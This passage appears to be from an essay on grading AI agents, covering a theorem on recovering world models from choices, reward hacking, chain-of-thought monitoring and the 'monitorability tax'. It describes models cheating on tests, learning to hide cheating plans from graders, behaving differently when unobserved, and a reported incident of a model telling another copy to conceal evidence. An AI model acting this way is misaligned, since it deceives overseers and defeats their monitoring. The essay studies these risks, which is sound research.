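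Cheating on a test may be rational. If an agent wants only the highest score, and has a 40% chance of passing honestly but a 90% chance of passing by reading the hidden answer, then reading it has the higher expected utility. On the view that only the choice counts, that agent chooses well. The tester objects to the agent's goal, or to its willingness to break the rules. If the agent wanted to do the task within the rules, reading the answer would be a bad choice, but the tester couldn't tell the two agents apart by their scores.

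### Whether broader tests would be enough

Someone who favours grading on results can reply that the tests are at fault. METR's tasks had loopholes, but testers can close them and add more tasks. In the drug example, the alphabetical and forgetful choosers looked as good as the calculating chooser only until the prices and probabilities changed. Guan's *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* sets out what a performance standard needs to specify, including the environments in which to test the agent and the score it must exceed. If the environments are varied enough, an agent may have to understand something about them to pass.

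In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that supports a version of this claim. They showed that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices. The main idea is to offer the agent bets in the form of goals. Suppose an agent is going to give drug A to 100 patients, and we want to find out what it has learned about the drug:

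1. Give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first and then have at most k patients recover, or press a blue button first and then have more than k recover.
2. The button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely.
3. Repeat this with every value of k, and note where it switches from blue to red.
4. If the drug works with probability 0.8, the best agent switches at k = 80. The chance that at most 79 patients recover is 44%, and the chance that at most 80 recover is 54%.
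5. Divide the switching point by 100 to get the probability, 0.8.

The method still works for an imperfect agent. Suppose the agent sometimes presses the wrong button, but always has at least 70% of the best possible chance of success. Its first switch to red must then come at 79, 80 or 81, which puts the drug's probability of working between 0.79 and 0.81. In general, the recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

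An agent's choices reveal much less about its model of the world when its goals are short-term. If drug A works with probability 0.8, an agent that only has to choose the better drug for one patient will choose A whether drug B works with probability 0.6 or 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that agents pursuing only immediate results need not contain such a model.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of possible states, and the agent can see the current one. The probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Few real software projects are like this. The agent must also do nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a certain length, which no test of 100 tasks could show.

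Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish how the agent chooses. It shows that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the probabilities, but the agent need not use those probabilities when it acts. A lookup table like Block's, with an entry for every goal and every situation, would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't establish which goals the agent will pursue when nobody supplies one, or whether it will behave the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. The experimenter supplies the goals, and the agent's success shows only that it can pursue them. Suppose a drug company builds a program that recommends the better drug in every test but the more profitable one whenever it can tell that the patient is real. The program could have a perfect model of both drugs, and more tests would expose it only if it mistook some of them for real cases.

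An accurate understanding of the environment can make this problem worse, because the environment includes the test. A model that understands how a test works is better able to find a loophole in it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation and showed considerable awareness of its situation.

### Rewarding the written reasoning

If grading results is not enough, one option is to reward models for good reasoning as well. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. OpenAI's practice in September 2026 was close to the opposite, since it hid the chain of thought from its automated graders.

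The reason is that a grader sees only what the model writes. A model can earn a better grade by reasoning better or by writing what the grader likes to read, and training strengthens whichever works. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a test and loses 1 if a grader finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The average rewards are:

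Work honestly: 0.4

Cheat and write down the plan: 1 − 1 = 0

Cheat without writing it down: 1

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1, and the model would have no incentive to hide its plan. The penalty could still help if the model couldn't cheat without writing out its plan, because honest work would then earn the most. But Baker and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, show that models can learn to cheat silently.

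Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders saw the chain of thought by mistake during some of the training of its recent models. The graders were language models whose scores affected the reward. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. This is some reassurance about an accident that affected part of the training, but it doesn't show that deliberately rewarding the chain of thought throughout training would be safe.

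Rewarding only results doesn't guarantee candid reasoning either. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well an observer can predict important facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. It finds that reinforcement learning at the scale used for current leading models does not seem to reduce monitorability much. Young cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. The two findings do not conflict, since the first is about monitorability and the second is about faithfulness.

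Keeping the reasoning readable can also cost money. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, a difference the company calls a "monitorability tax". Lightman and colleagues had hoped that safety would come with better performance, since in their experiments the method they considered safer also gave better answers.

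METR praised OpenAI in June for not training against the chain of thought, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because testers who could catch the model cheating and hiding what it had done would probably also notice something worse, such as an attempt to gain power. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A clean record is reassuring only if testers would probably have caught any misbehaviour, and METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

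The case against rewarding visible reasoning doesn't apply equally to everything a model does on the way to a result. Uesato and colleagues use "process" for any series of actions that people judge one at a time, not just written thoughts. A grader doesn't need to read a model's chain of thought to penalise it for opening a file of hidden answers, because the computer records which files the model opens. The model may look for a way round this too, but it has to change what it does, not just what it writes. A grader can also mark a proof the model submits, since the proof is part of what the user asked for.

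A hospital that trains a program to recommend drugs could therefore reward it for the drug it recommends and the calculation it shows the patient, and penalise it for consulting records it has no permission to use. The hospital could leave the chain of thought ungraded and have inspectors read it for signs of trouble. This separation would be imperfect because the same network writes the calculation and the chain of thought, so training that changes one may change the other. If the hospital also retrained the program every time inspectors objected to its chain of thought, and kept only the versions they no longer objected to, it would in effect be rewarding the chain of thought.
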